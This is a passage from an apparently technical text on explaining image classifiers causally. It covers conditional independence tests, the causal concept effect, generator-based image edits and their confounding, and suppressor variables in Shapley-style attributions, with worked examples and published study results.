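They tested this on noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to tell the classes apart. The network was so simple that it could detect only one pattern, and the researchers could see which one. All seven were almost perfectly correlated with the output. Within each class, however, random noise made each pattern slightly stronger or weaker, and only the strength of the pattern the network detected was related to the output. The test flagged only that pattern.

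This worked because the noise affected each pixel independently. Real features tend to appear together even among images with the same label. In the running example, suppose the label matches the presence of a circle in a random 90% of images. Among images with a positive label, those with a rectangle average 0.88 and those without one average 0.65, because images with rectangles are still more likely to contain circles. The test would wrongly indicate that the classifier uses rectangles. FCI would avoid this mistake if the circle were on the list, because it would also compare images with the same circle value.

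The test can also miss the feature that matters most. If the label matched the circle in every image, all images with the same label would get the same score. No feature could then be related to the score within a class, so the test would not flag any feature, including the circle.

Reimers and colleagues also applied the test to photographs of 80 kinds of objects. Their classifier was trained on randomly mirrored images, so an object's horizontal position should have mattered little. The test flagged horizontal position for 10 kinds of objects and vertical position for 51. For a classifier of two sparrow species, the test flagged neither the size nor the colour of the markings that bird guides use to tell the species apart. The researchers took this to mean that the network used other features, but with only 120 photographs the test could easily have missed a real dependence.

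### Skin lesions and cauliflowers

The group's results for skin lesions reversed in a second study. In 2020, the test indicated that a prize-winning classifier used a lesion's symmetry to recognise seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not to recognise melanoma. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) trained 15 versions of the same design. Symmetry appeared to matter for all nine melanoma versions and for none of the six keratosis versions. The two studies used different images and statistical tests, and the retrained networks may have learned different features, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely on a single result.

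The 2021 study also included an ensemble of networks with eight outputs, bringing the total to 23 classifier outputs. It ran three independence tests for each feature and counted the feature as used if at least two were positive. The tests often disagreed. For the number of distinct structures in a lesion, a test that detects only linear relationships was positive for 4 of the 23 outputs, while one that also detects nonlinear relationships was positive for 20.

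As a check, the researchers included four features that should hardly matter, such as the lesion's orientation and the image's number in the archive. The vote flagged these in only 3 of 92 cases according to the results table, or 2 according to the text. Two of the cases in the table involved the archive number, which is not part of the network's input. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the source probably affects both the number and the image's appearance. The source would then be a common cause other than the label, and the method assumes there are none.

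The same problem affects the study's more worrying findings. The vote flagged the patient's age for 20 of the 23 outputs and coloured patches beside the lesion for 22. The patches came from a study of moles in children, whose skin may differ from adults' in other ways that a network can detect. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that human-named features overlap and that an analyst must decide which information belongs to each.

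Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues concluded in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* that their experiments did not support earlier claims of bias. Their two networks learned features that dermatologists consider important, and still classified lesions satisfactorily when some of those features were removed. The two results are compatible because a network may use a feature even if it can classify satisfactorily without it.

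Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, used the test on models that judge from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. They had 194 test images and eight features. They compared a base model, a version with some unreliable predictions reversed, and a network that had never been trained on cauliflowers:

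| Feature | Base model | Adjusted model | Untrained on cauliflowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the head | Used | Used | Not used |
| Average brightness | Used | Used | Not used |
| Recording date | Used | Not used | Not used |
| Plant diameter, amount of weeds, position in the field (three features) | Not used | Not used | Not used |

Farmers judge ripeness by the size of the head, so the first row is encouraging, but leaves hide the head in these images. Penzel and colleagues suggest that the network infers the head's size from what is visible. It might equally respond to some visible sign of growth that accompanies a large head. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, and a farmer would need to know which is right to tell what the model would predict for an unusual plant with a large head and small leaves.

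The recording date is not in the pixels either. It was related to brightness, probably because the weather differed from day to day, and later images also showed older plants. The adjusted model's "not used" result for the date means only that the test found no significant dependence. When the researchers plotted the adjusted model's scores against the date, they still saw an upward trend, though weaker than the base model's. They note that such plots do not show what would happen if someone changed a feature. For brightness, at least, an analyst can test this by brightening the images and rerunning the models.

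## Can edited or generated images settle which features matter?

Brightening an image and rerunning the classifier is an experiment, whereas the methods in the previous section only compare unedited images. A classifier's output is a fixed function of the pixels, so if the output changes after an edit, the edit caused the change. The analyst can conclude this without a surrogate or a causal discovery algorithm.

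It is hard to make two images that differ only in the intended feature. Software can brighten every pixel by the same amount, but to remove a beard it has to generate the chin underneath. If the new face also looks younger, the change in the output combines the effects of beard and age. A valid edit therefore changes the chosen feature, preserves every other feature that could affect the output, and leaves no seams or blur that the classifier might respond to. These requirements apply to questions about a finished photograph. For a question about the scene, such as what happens if someone drains the lake, the edit must also include the effects of that change.

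Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, set out what an image generator must do to help answer questions about the scene. Their method sets one feature in a causal graph, resamples the features it affects, and uses a generator to draw the result. The generator has to start from the original photograph, because many different pictures fit the same list of features, and it has to draw combinations that rarely occur in real photographs. They found no generator that could do all this in 2019. Many generators learned from a critic, a second network that penalises unrealistic pictures. The critic would penalise a woman with a moustache, because the training photographs contain hardly any. The generator might then leave out the moustache, or make the face less feminine so that the moustache fits.

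They avoided the problem by using a collection of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that contains every combination of six properties, including the object's shape and the colours of the floor and wall. This let them look up each edited image instead of generating it. They trained a classifier on a selection of scenes in which the floor colour depended on the label. The wall colour did not, but it was correlated with the label because of how they selected the scenes. For one misclassified image, they tried every value of each property in turn, and only a different floor colour corrected the prediction.

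### The Causal Concept Effect

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues gave a formula for the average result of such experiments. For a yes-or-no concept C, an image I and a classifier f, the effect is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

The subscript g stands for the process that produces the images, such as a camera, a drawing program or someone pasting objects onto scenes. The formula assumes that we can set C while the other concepts keep their values, an assumption that fails for concepts that exclude each other.

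In the running example, the circle's CaCE is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the rectangle's is 0. A plain comparison of images with and without a rectangle would give the rectangle 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The circle's marginal SHAP score of 0.40 is half its CaCE because the score compares an image with the average image.

When researchers can't rerun the process that produced the images, they need to approximate it. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network turns the code back into an image. Their decoder also receives the class label and the concept, so they can change the concept while keeping the code fixed. One estimator, Dec-CaCE, draws a random code, decodes it once with the concept and once without, and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images. The other, EncDec-CaCE,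 encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept reversed, and compares the classifier's outputs for the new image and the original. EncDec-CaCE can explain the classifier's output for a particular image or for a group of images, such as those the classifier got wrong.

To check both estimators against known answers, they drew images of a single bar and trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green, and they could measure its true effect by redrawing any bar in the other colour.

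| Red share, horizontal bars | Red share, vertical bars | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Plain association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The classifier in the first row did not use colour. But 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars were horizontal, so even a perfect classifier would predict "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars. In the last row, colour almost always predicted the orientation. The plain association was therefore 1.00, although recolouring a bar changed the output by only 0.58 on average.

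Dec-CaCE was within 0.05 of the true effect every time. EncDec-CaCE captured only about half of the effect in the last two rows and almost none of it in the second. This may be partly because it compares a real image with a generated one, so flaws in the generated image affect only one side of the comparison. EncDec-CaCE did much better on coloured handwritten digits, where both estimators came within 0.005 of true effects between 0.058 and 0.094. The plain association on these digits ranged from 0.118 to 0.154.

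The researchers then pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. Classifiers did not use the object when the two scenes were easy to tell apart, so the researchers chose scenes that look alike. With the object in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers, the true effect was 0.13. Dec-CaCE gave 0.15, EncDec-CaCE 0.08 and the plain association 0.23. With the object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, the true effect was 0.69. Dec-CaCE gave 0.65, EncDec-CaCE 0.35 and the plain association 0.84.

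The true effect of blonde hair was not available for a classifier that distinguished men from women in photographs of celebrities. The researchers therefore changed the hair colour with StarGAN, a different generator known for realistic edits of this kind, and used the resulting effect as a reference. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training photographs were blonde, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.52, Dec-CaCE 0.59, EncDec-CaCE 0.51 and the plain association 0.75.

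EncDec-CaCE stayed within about 0.01 of the StarGAN figure in all five versions of the face collection. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated both figures by comparing each real photograph with its edited copy. That procedure had underestimated large effects for the bars and the pasted objects, so both figures could be too low.

### Matched synthetic faces

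Researchers have also used generated faces to re-examine a well-known audit finding that three commercial systems misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women far more often than that of other people. The audit used photographs of members of six national parliaments. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) asked whether skin colour caused these errors or was only correlated with their cause.

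The researchers used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. People rated 5,000 of its faces for attributes such as skin colour and hair length, and a linear model found the direction in the space of numbers that best predicted each attribute. At first, moving along the hair-length direction to shorten the hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers removed from each direction the part that overlapped with the others.

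They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these faces as well. When the ratings differed from what the generator was supposed to produce, as in one set where raters saw a man instead of a woman, the researchers used the ratings. After they removed unrealistic or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, 5,335 faces were left.

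They trained two gender classifiers of their own. On the parliament photographs, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the synthetic faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all mattered. The classifiers tended to mistake short-haired women for men, and almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliament photographs had short hair. This probably made an effect of hair length look like an effect of skin colour.

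The results on parliament photographs suggest reducing errors by adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while those on synthetic faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour. But the synthetic-face result doesn't refute the original audit, which correctly reported that the classifiers made more errors on dark-skinned women in the parliament photographs, whatever the cause. The synthetic-face result also applies only to two research classifiers from 2020, because Balakrishnan and colleagues chose not to test commercial systems.

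Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the approach to models that judge whether two pictures show the same person. They generated six versions of each of 100 starting faces, covering two genders and three racial groups, and varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of every version. Nine people judged each of the resulting 48,000 pairs. All three models tested were more accurate for White faces than for Black or East Asian ones.

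This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because the task was different and the edits changed facial features as well as skin colour. Liang and colleagues did not run the same models on real photographs, so their study can't show whether an observational test would have led to a different conclusion. They also found the directions for race and gender by labelling faces with an existing classifier. The 2020 study had used human raters for this step to keep a classifier's biases out of the edits.

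### Gradual edits

Current image-editing models can follow written instructions, so researchers no longer have to find a direction for each feature. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a 2026 paper, use such a model to change one photograph in small steps. The editing model works by repeatedly predicting the noise in an image and removing it. At each stage it makes one prediction that takes account of the instruction, e(instruction), and one that does not, e(none). It then combines them:

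$$\bar e = e(\text{none})+s\,\bigl[e(\text{instruction})-e(\text{none})\bigr]$$

A larger s makes the edit stronger. With an instruction to make a dog's fur black, raising s from about 1 to 15 produces a series of pictures with darker and darker fur. The researchers run the classifier on every picture and average the size of the change per step:

$$\text{score}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl|\nabla_x F(I_{x_k})\bigr|$$

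Here m is the number of pictures, F is the classifier's output and the gradient is the slope of F along the series. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. With only two pictures, the score is the absolute difference between the classifier's outputs for them, which is similar to an unsigned CaCE for a single image.

Intermediate pictures matter when an effect reverses. If someone's hair goes from brown through grey to white, an age classifier might first raise its estimate and then lower it, because some young people bleach their hair. Suppose the probability of "old" is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 along the series. Comparing only the first and last pictures would suggest that hair colour has no effect, although the output changes by 0.2 at every step. The score doesn't show the direction of the change, and it depends on the size of the steps.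 Random fluctuations can also raise it, so the researchers shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the score for the true order is unusual.

One experiment tested the method on three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One network was trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light-coloured dog changed the answers of both biased networks but not the unbiased one. Yet the scores barely differed, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. The contrast was clearer after lightening all the dark cats in the test set and averaging the outputs, which gave 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one. Darkening the background behind the dog produced scores of at most 0.0006 and changed no answers. These effects were still statistically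 significant, so significance alone is a poor guide to whether a feature matters.

The method can also test whether networks rely on the coloured patches in some photographs of harmless moles. Earlier tests on annotated images had suggested that they do, but the photographs with patches came from a study of children, so the networks might have been responding to children's skin. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended patches into melanoma photographs and left the skin unchanged. For four network designs trained with patches on half of the harmless moles, the scores ranged from 0.0021 to 0.0053, while networks trained without patches scored 0.0006 or less. For one of the biased networks, a ResNet18, the average prediction changed from melanoma to harmless as the patches were blended in. These were not the networks from the earlier tests, but the experiment shows that a network can learn to rely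 on the patches themselves.

They also tested how well different methods indicate whether an edit will change a network's output. For the two biased cat-and-dog networks, their score was right 82–84% of the time, while Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that scores image regions, was right 59–61% of the time. For skin lesions, the figures were 93–96% and 73–76%. The comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the network's responses to the edit being tested, whereas for Kernel SHAP they used only the difference between its heatmaps before and after the edit.

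The effect of a feature can also change during training. When the researchers greyed a young person's hair in one photograph, the effect on a DenseNet's output rose and fell sharply from one round of training to the next. The network classified the original photograph correctly after every round, so its accuracy on that photograph did not reveal these changes.

### How confounding returns through the generator

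A generator learns which features go together from the same kind of photographs as the classifier, and it can reproduce those associations in its edits. In the circle-and-rectangle collection, only 20% of the images without a rectangle contain a circle. Suppose an editing program that learned from this collection removes rectangles from images with both shapes, but also erases the circle in a quarter of them. The average output after the edit is

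$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

The output was 0.90 before the edit, so removing the rectangle appears to lower it by 0.20, although the classifier ignores rectangles. Editing more images would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. The error would be larger if a program drew typical examples with and without a rectangle instead of editing the original image, because those examples would reproduce the whole association of 0.48.

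When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair in a synthetic face, the generator often added a beard. They think this may be why long hair did not increase the error rate for men, since a beard makes a face easier to recognise as male. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. The raters had recorded beards, so the researchers could adjust for them statistically. But the researchers noticed the earrings only after the rating was finished, so earrings were a hidden confounder.

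Newer editing models make similar mistakes. The supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* describes two failed attempts to change the brightness of a background. The model changed the animal more than the background in one attempt, and in the other it changed the background correctly but replaced the animal with a different one. For this edit, the researchers instead used a simple filter that brightens or darkens pixels near the edge of the picture. The filter could also affect the animal, and with strong settings the unbiased network mistook some dogs for cats.

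Training a generator on more photographs may not fix this. In *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024), Pan and Bareinboim proved that the correct distribution of edited images is almost never identifiable from ordinary images alone. The drawing programs in the running example produce identical collections but respond differently to a forced rectangle, so training a generator only on the collection can't determine which response it should reproduce.

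Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, measured how much this matters. They made pictures of the digits 0 and 1 on green or blue backgrounds, with a hidden variable that influenced both the digit and the colour. If someone set the digit to 1 in every picture, 60% of the backgrounds would be blue. Three standard types of generator produced blue backgrounds for 77–81% of the 1s, because they copied the association in the training pictures. Pan and Bareinboim's causal generator produced 62%, close to the true 60%. But it gave nearly the same answer each time the researchers retrained it from a new random start, and this consistency could easily be mistaken for certainty. The observed pictures are compatible with any share from 42% to 88%. This range comes from the same kind of bounds that applied to the rectangle's effect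 when the circle was missing from the records.

To explore this range, Chen and colleagues train a series of generators that fit the observed pictures about equally well but make different predictions about interventions. Each generator sorts the pictures into a fixed number of hidden groups, which play the part of the hidden confounder. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=D-\gamma H$$

where D measures how badly the generator fits the data and H measures how uncertain it is about which group each picture belongs to. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, so a larger γ rewards more uncertainty. The researchers train one generator for each of several values of γ and keep those that still fit the data. They call this a causal bootstrap, since it produces a set of answers instead of one.

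The method relies on training having brought D to a local minimum at γ = 0, so a small change in γ barely increases D. Under certain smoothness conditions, the loss of fit provably grows with γ², while the predicted images change in proportion to γ. Halving a small γ therefore halves the change in the predictions but cuts the loss of fit to a quarter.

Another test of the method used photographs of faces, where the intervention set whether a person looked young and the outcome was heavy makeup. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest predictions across four values of γ.

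| Intervention | Outcome | True share | Range the data allow | Range from the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit set to 0 | Blue background | 40% | 28–82% | 49–72% |
| Digit set to 1 | Blue background | 60% | 42–88% | 54–83% |
| Face set to not young | Heavy makeup | 33% | 26–73% | 40–57% |
| Face set to young | Heavy makeup | 46% | 14–67% | 39–51% |

The bootstrap's range missed the true share in two of the four cases. Chen and colleagues say that the procedure is not guaranteed to cover every possible answer, and that γ does not measure the strength of the confounding. An analyst can use the bootstrap to show that a single generator's answer is uncertain, but would be wrong to treat its lowest and highest predictions as limits. The range that the data allow gives safer limits, if the analyst can calculate it.

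### Checking an edit

An analyst can check the whole procedure by testing it on a feature whose effect is already known. Goyal and colleagues did this twice with the coloured digits. As a positive control, they changed the digit itself, which should have a large effect. They measured effects as the average change in probability over the ten possible digits. A perfect switch from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1, so the largest possible effect is 0.2, and they estimated 0.152. As a negative control, they added a meaningless label to a random half of the images and estimated its effect as 0.003, close to the correct value of 0.

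They warn that passing these tests does not prove an estimate correct, although failing them suggests that it is badly wrong. Their negative control was also easy to pass, because a random label is unrelated to every other feature and so nothing leads a generator to change other features along with it. The editing program that erases circles along with rectangles would pass this test and still report a false effect of 0.20. A harder control is a feature that is correlated with others but that the classifier is known to ignore, such as bar colour in the 60/40 collection. An analyst can train such a classifier on images in which the feature is unrelated to the label, then test the editing program with that classifier.

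The analyst can also check what else changed in the edited images. In the running example, people who look at them will find that the circle is missing from a quarter. The output falls by 0.8 in those images and doesn't change in the rest, so losing the circle accounts for the entire effect. The analyst could discard the failed edits, but this can make the remaining images unrepresentative. For instance, if the program mostly erases small circles, the remaining images will mostly have large ones.

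Balakrishnan and colleagues kept imperfect edits and used a regression to separate the effects of the rated attributes. They note that this works only if the regression includes every relevant attribute and leaves out any that the edited attribute influences. Raters record only what they are asked about, so this check, like a feature list, can miss a relevant attribute. Looking at the edited pictures before deciding what to rate would help, and might have revealed the earrings in time to include them.

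Changing a physical object and photographing it again avoids the need for a generator. Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus as they rotated on a turntable. They then used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each photograph with descriptions of the animals. The photographs matched the correct animal best when the toy stood sideways to the camera and worst when it faced towards or away from it. Only the orientation changed, along with any light and shadow that depended on it. This method is practical for toys, but pneumonia can't be added to or removed from a patient in the same way.

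When only generated edits are possible, an analyst can repeat the experiment with a second generator. If the results differ, at least one generator is changing something it shouldn't. Agreement is less informative, because two generators trained on similar photographs may make the same unwanted change, such as adding beards to men with long hair. A better comparison would use methods likely to fail in different ways. To remove a rectangle, for example, an analyst could run a learned editing program and also paint over the shape by hand. Painting might leave a visible patch, but it would not erase a circle elsewhere in the picture, as the program might.

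## Does an attribution show what causes the label in the world?

A clean edit shows how a classifier responds to a feature, but not how that feature relates to the label in the world. For example, an effusion can raise the pneumonia score even when pneumonia caused the effusion. A classifier can even respond to a feature that has no relation to the label, and the best possible classifier often has to use such features.

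### Breakfast and blood glucose

A suppressor is a feature that helps a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Martin and Haufe's diabetes test contains one. In their model, the patient's glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and is unrelated to diabetes.

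The reading is a collider, so once it is known, a big breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes. Take a patient with a reading of 140 who ate 80 units of carbohydrate. The equation implies these probabilities of diabetes:

| Known about the patient | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.150 |
| Carbohydrate | 0.150 |
| Glucose | 0.614 |
| Both | 0.369 |

The Shapley values are therefore

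$$\phi_C=\tfrac12(0.150-0.150)+\tfrac12(0.369-0.614)=-0.12,\qquad \phi_G=\tfrac12(0.614-0.150)+\tfrac12(0.369-0.150)=0.34$$

A doctor should take the breakfast into account in this way. But the score of −0.12 is collider bias. It comes entirely from comparing patients with the same reading, and it would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect model.

### Setting the other features

Martin and Haufe remove this bias with cc-Shapley values, where "cc" stands for causal context. They intervene on the other features instead of conditioning on them:

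$$\phi^{cc}_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_i,\,do(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_S)]\Bigr)$$

Here Y is the true label, and feature i is only observed. If a technician types 140 into every patient's record, whatever the meter showed, the recorded number carries no information about breakfast or diabetes. Patients who ate 80 units of carbohydrate have a 15% chance of diabetes, like everyone else, so carbohydrate contributes nothing whether it is added first or second, and its score is 0.

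The glucose score stays at 0.34. Serving every patient the same breakfast reveals as much about diabetes as observing what they chose to eat, because nothing in the model affects both the breakfast and the disease. Knowing the breakfast therefore still helps interpret the glucose result, but this contribution is counted in the glucose score. A drawback is that the scores no longer sum to the change in probability. They total 0.34, while the probability rose by only 0.22.

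A cc-Shapley value isn't a causal effect either. Glucose scores 0.34, even though lowering it with insulin would not cure diabetes. Martin and Haufe deliberately leave feature i unset. If they set it too, as do-Shapley values do, both features would score 0. This would correctly show that neither causes diabetes, but it wouldn't help someone looking for signs of the disease.

Scoring each feature alone is a simpler way to avoid collider bias, but it misses features that matter only in combination, as in the earlier XOR example. If such features cause the label, cc-Shapley values still give them credit.

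The method needs a known causal graph and no hidden confounders. It is also slow because it must fit two models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features. Martin and Haufe have not applied it to images. They point out that a variable in a causal graph must mean the same thing throughout the dataset, but a pixel may show a wing in one photograph and sky in the next. An analyst would first need a reliable table of concepts, and producing one has its own problems.

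One test of the idea used 3,000 random linear models with eight features each. It measured how strongly one feature predicted the label alone, with a second feature observed, and with the second feature set by intervention. When the second feature acted almost purely as a collider, observing it usually changed the result a lot, while setting it left the result unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal graph from the data, which is possible for linear models with suitable noise but not in general.

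In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. Its ordinary Shapley values made it appear to lower the risk, while its cc-Shapley values had the right direction. The researchers also used real measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one of them. By itself, the protein PKC had a slight positive relationship with the target. Its Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct scores for the proteins.

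### A watermark that the classifier subtracts

Suppressors occur in pictures too. The following example adapts one from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. A classifier receives the brightness of two patches, one showing an animal and one showing plain background. On a scale where 0 is mid-grey, dogs have a brightness of 1, cats −1 and the background 0. Half of the pictures of each animal have a translucent watermark that adds 2 to both patches. The classifier subtracts the background patch from the animal patch:

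| Picture (25% each) | Animal patch | Background patch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, no watermark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, watermark | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat, no watermark | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cat, watermark | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The classifier is always right, and it needs the background patch to tell a watermarked cat from an unmarked dog. For the watermarked cat, marginal SHAP multiplies each patch's weight by its distance from the average, which is 1 for both patches:

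$$\phi_{\text{animal}}=1\times(1-1)=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{background}}=-1\times(2-1)=-1$$

All the credit for recognising the cat goes to the watermark patch, which contains no part of the cat. Conditional SHAP gives each patch −0.5. A reader could easily conclude that the watermark indicates a cat, although it is just as common on pictures of dogs.

The marginal score still correctly measures an input effect. Painting the watermark out of the background patch alone changes the output from −1 to 1, so the classifier now labels the image a dog. Removing the whole watermark changes both patches and leaves the output at −1, so the watermark's feature effect is zero. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target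 could be suppressors in photographs.

Tests that delete highly ranked pixels don't detect the problem. Without the background patch, the classifier would have to guess for half of the pictures, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%. An attribution that ranks the patch highly therefore scores well on these tests. Wilming and colleagues proved the same for two common deletion and shuffling measures in a more general model with random noise.

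### Watermarks and brightness in trained networks

In a well-known case from 2019, a heatmap for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the heatmap seemed to reveal a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the heatmap would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained networks in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each did, and in the third no picture did. The table shows how often, in percent, a network gave a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat:

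| Training setting | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92 | 79 | 86 |
| Balanced | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| No watermark | 85 | 87 | 90 |

The first row shows that networks in the confounded setting did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated a dog, which means they had learned the shortcut. A method that finds informative features should therefore give the watermark more importance in these networks than in the balanced ones.

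Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to each test picture, once with the watermark and once without. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels, ignoring signs, by the average over the whole picture, so 2 means twice the average. They also ran a simple edge filter, which never consults a network. For pictures of cats, the averages for the edge filter and for Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, were:

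| Source of the importance scores | Watermark present | Watermark absent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP, confounded training | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| Gradient SHAP, balanced training | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Gradient SHAP, no watermark in training | 2.38 | 1.16 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.07 |

Across the five methods, whether the test picture contained the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2–3%. Networks trained without watermarks assigned the watermark the most importance. The researchers conclude that importance depends mainly on salience, which is how much a structure stands out because of its brightness or sharp edges, and much less on how much information the structure gives about the label.

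A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded setting, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures scored 97 on similar pictures and 64 when brightness was unrelated to the class. The researchers stored each picture as hue, lightness and saturation, and compared the importance of the lightness values with the average of all three. For four of the five methods, brightening a picture raised the relative importance of lightness and darkening lowered it, in every training setting. The exception was deconvolution, an older technique that traces a network's activity back to the pixels.

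The choice of reference may account for part of this result. Gradient SHAP used an all-zero reference, which is black in the usual encoding, so bright pixels differ from it most. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding in the watermark study, so that zero meant white, the networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one other method, the bright watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. With integrated gradients, it did so in two of the three settings. With the remaining two methods, the watermark still mostly raised the area's importance, as it did with the edge filter.

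The experiments also compare importance scores with how informative the watermark is about the label, rather than with how much removing it would change the output. A network that has never seen a watermark may well react strongly to one, and a high score would then correctly reflect the watermark's effect on the output. The results are therefore stronger evidence that heatmaps are unreliable for finding shortcuts than that they describe the network inaccurately. The experiments used only standard convolutional networks, with the attribution methods at their default settings. Even so, a highlighted watermark isn't enough to show that a network has learned to associate it with a class.

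### Should a suppressor get credit?

Haufe and colleagues want attributions to have the "statistical association property", meaning that a feature gets a nonzero score only if it is statistically related to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues for the same requirement because people are likely to misinterpret suppressors, which could have severe consequences in high-stakes uses. For example, a doctor who sees importance assigned to healthy tissue may reject a sound classifier, or a scientist may pursue a feature that has nothing to do with the disease.

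The opposing view is that an attribution should describe the model, whatever the model uses. Janzing and colleagues take this view, and Chen and colleagues accept it for applications where the explanation needs to be true to the model. One formal version is the sensitivity rule from the paper that introduced integrated gradients. If an input and its reference differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a nonzero score.

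No attribution method can satisfy both sensitivity and the association property. The watermarked cat has patches of 1 and 2, and the unmarked dog has patches of 1 and 0. They differ only in the background patch, and the classifier gives them different outputs, so sensitivity requires a nonzero score for that patch. The association property requires a score of zero because the patch is unrelated to the label. Both pictures occur in the collection, so the comparison is realistic.

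The two sides are answering different questions. An engineer deciding which inputs to drop needs to know that the classifier depends on the background patch, while someone who wants to know how cats differ from dogs needs to know that the patch is irrelevant. Haufe and colleagues largely accept this. They write that most existing methods try to find the features a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a doctor and a developer at once. Their example is a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. A nonzero score doesn't show whether the model is using the attribute to predict performance or to subtract its influence from other information.

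But they go too far in treating the association property as necessary for checking models. Suppose a new photographer's watermark covers the animal but not the background. A watermarked cat then has an animal patch of 1 and a background patch of 0, so the classifier labels it a dog. An engineer can foresee this error only by knowing that the classifier subtracts the background, and an explanation that assigned the background patch no importance would hide that subtraction.

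The association property does not establish a cause either. Haufe and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient. The glucose reading is statistically related to diabetes, and the watermark in the confounded setting is statistically related to dogs, but changing the reading or the watermark would not change the patient's disease or the animal's species.

### Why SHAP's developers warn against causal advice

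Dillon and colleagues illustrate their warning in the SHAP documentation with a simulated company that wants customers to renew their subscriptions. They trained a model on eight customer features and compared its SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation.

| Feature | Relation to renewal according to SHAP | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |
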